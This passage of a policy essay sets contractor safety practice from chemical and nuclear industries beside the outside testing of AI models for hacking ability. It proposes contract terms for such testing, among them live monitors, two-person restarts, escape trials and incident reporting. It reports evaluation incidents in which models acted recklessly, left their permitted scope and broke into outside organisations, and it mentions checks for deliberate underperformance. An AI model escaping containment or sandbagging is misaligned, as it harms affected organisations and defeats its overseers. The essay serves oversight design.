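| Shared permit to work | Anthropic's checks before each evaluation | Nobody from the developer has to approve the start |
| Duties on both companies | Testers' commitments, which Anthropic also follows in its own tests | No list of what the developer must tell the tester |
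| Independent choice and payment, with re-checks | METR takes no fee from the leading developers | Developers still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats a random sample of tests |
| Pre-qualification | Testers must commit to the practices | A commitment says little about past performance |
| Common training | Embedded evaluators use the developer's offices and tools | Firms that test on their own premises may get no equivalent |
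| Intelligent customer duty | Outside reviews of a developer's risk reports | No minimum in-house capability |
| Keeping records when a contractor changes | Guidance on what evaluation reports should contain | No required handover |
| Limit on layers of subcontractors | Apparently none | The developer may not know who does the work |
| Shared accident statistics | Legal duties to report the most serious incidents | No register of lesser incidents and near misses |

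Verification before work starts has the clearest counterpart in the AI companies' rules. The duties on both parties have only a partial one, because Anthropic's list mostly covers what the tester must do, while the American chemical rule also requires the operator to explain the hazards it knows about. Anthropic knew of hazards it could have explained, since its earlier reports on its models had already described the motivated reasoning and recklessness that appeared in the 2026 incidents. A tester that knew about those tendencies might have doubted sooner that a single barrier was enough.

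The most important gap seems to be the lack of a minimum requirement for in-house capability. The EU code expects a developer's management to give adequate staff and resources to the people who handle risk, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to judge a contractor's test. British nuclear sites also buy in expertise, but an inspector can ask them how they would recognise a bad result.

Lacking a limit on subcontracting matters less, since only tentative judgement supports such limits in the nuclear industry. A developer could get much of the benefit by requiring its tester to name every firm involved.

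The case for a shared incident register is better. Anthropic's search in July led to warnings for three other developers, but it began only because OpenAI had disclosed an accident of its own. With a register, that kind of warning wouldn't depend on one company's decision to publish. California will publish an annual anonymized summary of reported incidents from 2027, but the law defines incidents narrowly, so the summary may leave out the minor events that testers could learn most from.

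### What METR found about Anthropic's monitoring

A developer's in-house capability includes monitoring its own models, which an outsider can check. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Anthropic had argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

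After reading Anthropic's internal report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. This is a useful result from what METR called a fairly lightweight review. But the review was based only on that report, so it could not find weaknesses that were missing from Anthropic's own account, whereas nuclear inspectors in Britain can go and look for themselves.

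Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It said its security work had missed third-party evaluations "above all". In a separate problem with training, automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. The guards at Y-12 explained away alarms in much the same way. A contract that relies on a monitor also needs a rule about who may dismiss an alarm.

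### Terms for a three-month contract

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm for 13 weeks to run 40 tests of an unreleased model's hacking ability, with the model's cyber safeguards reduced. The terms below would apply the industrial controls to that job.

| Subject | Term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and fee | A body that neither company controls chooses the tester from qualified firms. The developer pays that body a fixed fee in advance, and the results don't affect what the tester receives. | Evidence: the Gujarat experiment, as part of a package |
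| Re-checks | A second team repeats eight tests, chosen at random, on the same saved model. The tester doesn't know which ones. | Evidence: the same experiment |
| Developer's staff | Two named employees must be able to build and judge the tests. Before work starts, they look for a fault that the tester has planted in a copy of the environment. | Judgement |
| Known hazards | The developer tells the tester in writing how the model has misbehaved before. The tester reports any new hazard it finds. | Judgement |
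| Permission to start | One person from each company checks the network from inside the environment and signs a permit for each batch of runs. Internet access needs a separate permit. | Judgement, supported by accident investigations |
| Scope | Every prompt lists the permitted targets and forbids all others. The tester confirms that each task has a solution. | Limited evidence: reruns of one model's transcripts for scope, and a pattern in the accidents for solvable tasks |
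| Stopping a run | A monitor ends any run that leaves its scope. Either company's duty engineer can also stop a run alone, but restarting it takes both. | Limited evidence for live monitors, from tests on old transcripts; judgement for the rest |
| Transcripts | The tester sends complete transcripts and network logs to the developer daily. The developer searches them for outside connections and keeps them for two years with the model version. The tester keeps a copy until the handover is complete. | Judgement |
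| Incidents | Whoever finds an incident tells the other company and any affected organisation within 24 hours. The tester also warns clients that used the same environment. The developer files any report required by law and publishes an account within 30 days; if it doesn't, the tester may. | Judgement |
| Subcontractors | The tester names each subcontractor in advance, and no subcontractor may hire another. | Tentative judgement |
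| Handover | The tester spends the last two weeks working with its successor, who repeats one old test. | Judgement |

Even the best-supported terms come from an experiment with pollution audits. AI may also lack a suitable body to choose the tester, and such a body would have only a few firms to choose from. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Until someone sets up such funding, a developer could still arrange the re-checks, although it's unclear from the experiment how well they would work alone.

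Eight re-checks would catch widespread carelessness more reliably than a single mistake. The sample would include at least one botched test about 61% of the time if the tester had botched four of the 40, but only 20% of the time if it had botched one.

The two-person rule for restarting a run is a response to OpenAI's accident in July, when the staff who let the evaluations resume didn't know what another team had noticed. A second signature helps only if the two signers know different things, so the developer's signer should be an employee who understands the test, and the tester's should be someone who worked on the environment. Both should also have to agree before anyone dismisses an alarm.

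Both companies need to keep the transcripts for a time, the tester to check its scoring and the developer to consult them after the tester has gone. Without old records, Anthropic could not have found the January incident that it disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A two-year retention period is arbitrary, but it would cover several generations of models.

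An outgoing evaluator should give its successor the transcripts, the environment's configuration, the discarded versions of each test, a record of near misses, and the reasons for its pass marks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a good checklist for reporting the results. It covers the claim under test, the tools and safeguards, the computing budget, and how the evaluator looked for cheating or deliberate underperformance.

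Leaving out one of these details can make old and new results impossible to compare. In one AISI cyber test, performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. A successor who didn't know the old budget might mistake the effect of a larger budget for a more dangerous model. METR handled a similar problem well when it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, by announcing the change and retesting models under the new set-up.

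If the successor's job is to check the developer's claims, it should record its own first assessment before reading its predecessor's conclusions. It should still get the information about containment and near misses on the first day, because having to rediscover a known hazard, such as an open internet connection, would not make it more independent.

### Cost, delay and confidentiality

The contract costs more than an ordinary one. Repeating eight of 40 tests adds 20% more testing, and the developer has to pay two teams for two weeks during the handover and keep two people who could probably be doing something else. In Gujarat, too, proper audits cost more than the old ones. A company as large as Anthropic can afford this. A small developer might reasonably use the full terms only for tests in which a model could do serious damage if it escaped.

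Delay is a harder problem. At Irregular's usual turnaround of two to three days, a full day of escape trials would lengthen the job by a third to a half. If the release date didn't move, the tester would have a day less for testing or review. The developer can avoid most of this delay by having the environment built and tested with an earlier version of the model. The new model should still get a short escape trial, since it may find a way out that the old one missed. The connection check before each batch should take only minutes.

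Developers have accepted much longer delays when they thought the reason was good enough. Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month in April 2026 to repair them. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

Confidentiality could make several of the terms unworkable. Under the standard terms OpenAI published in 2025, a tester may use its confidential work product only for its work for OpenAI and may not disclose it to others. A departing tester would therefore need OpenAI's permission to brief its successor, which OpenAI could give in the original contract. The tester may also object, because it sells its methods. It could keep its unused tasks private and charge for the handover, provided the successor learns enough to understand the old results.

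The conflict is sharpest over publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had the final say over which parts of evaluators' work went into its own reports on new models. METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions to it. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check them.

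That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it makes the outside check much less useful to the public. The arrangement for METR's six embedded staff is a better compromise. Syzov (2026) reported in Ukrainian for InternetUA that Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

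The contract's terms on incidents and handover require some disclosure but not publication. The next evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement. An organisation that a model has broken into needs to know which systems the model reached, when, and what it took or changed. A developer can share those details without revealing how the model was trained.
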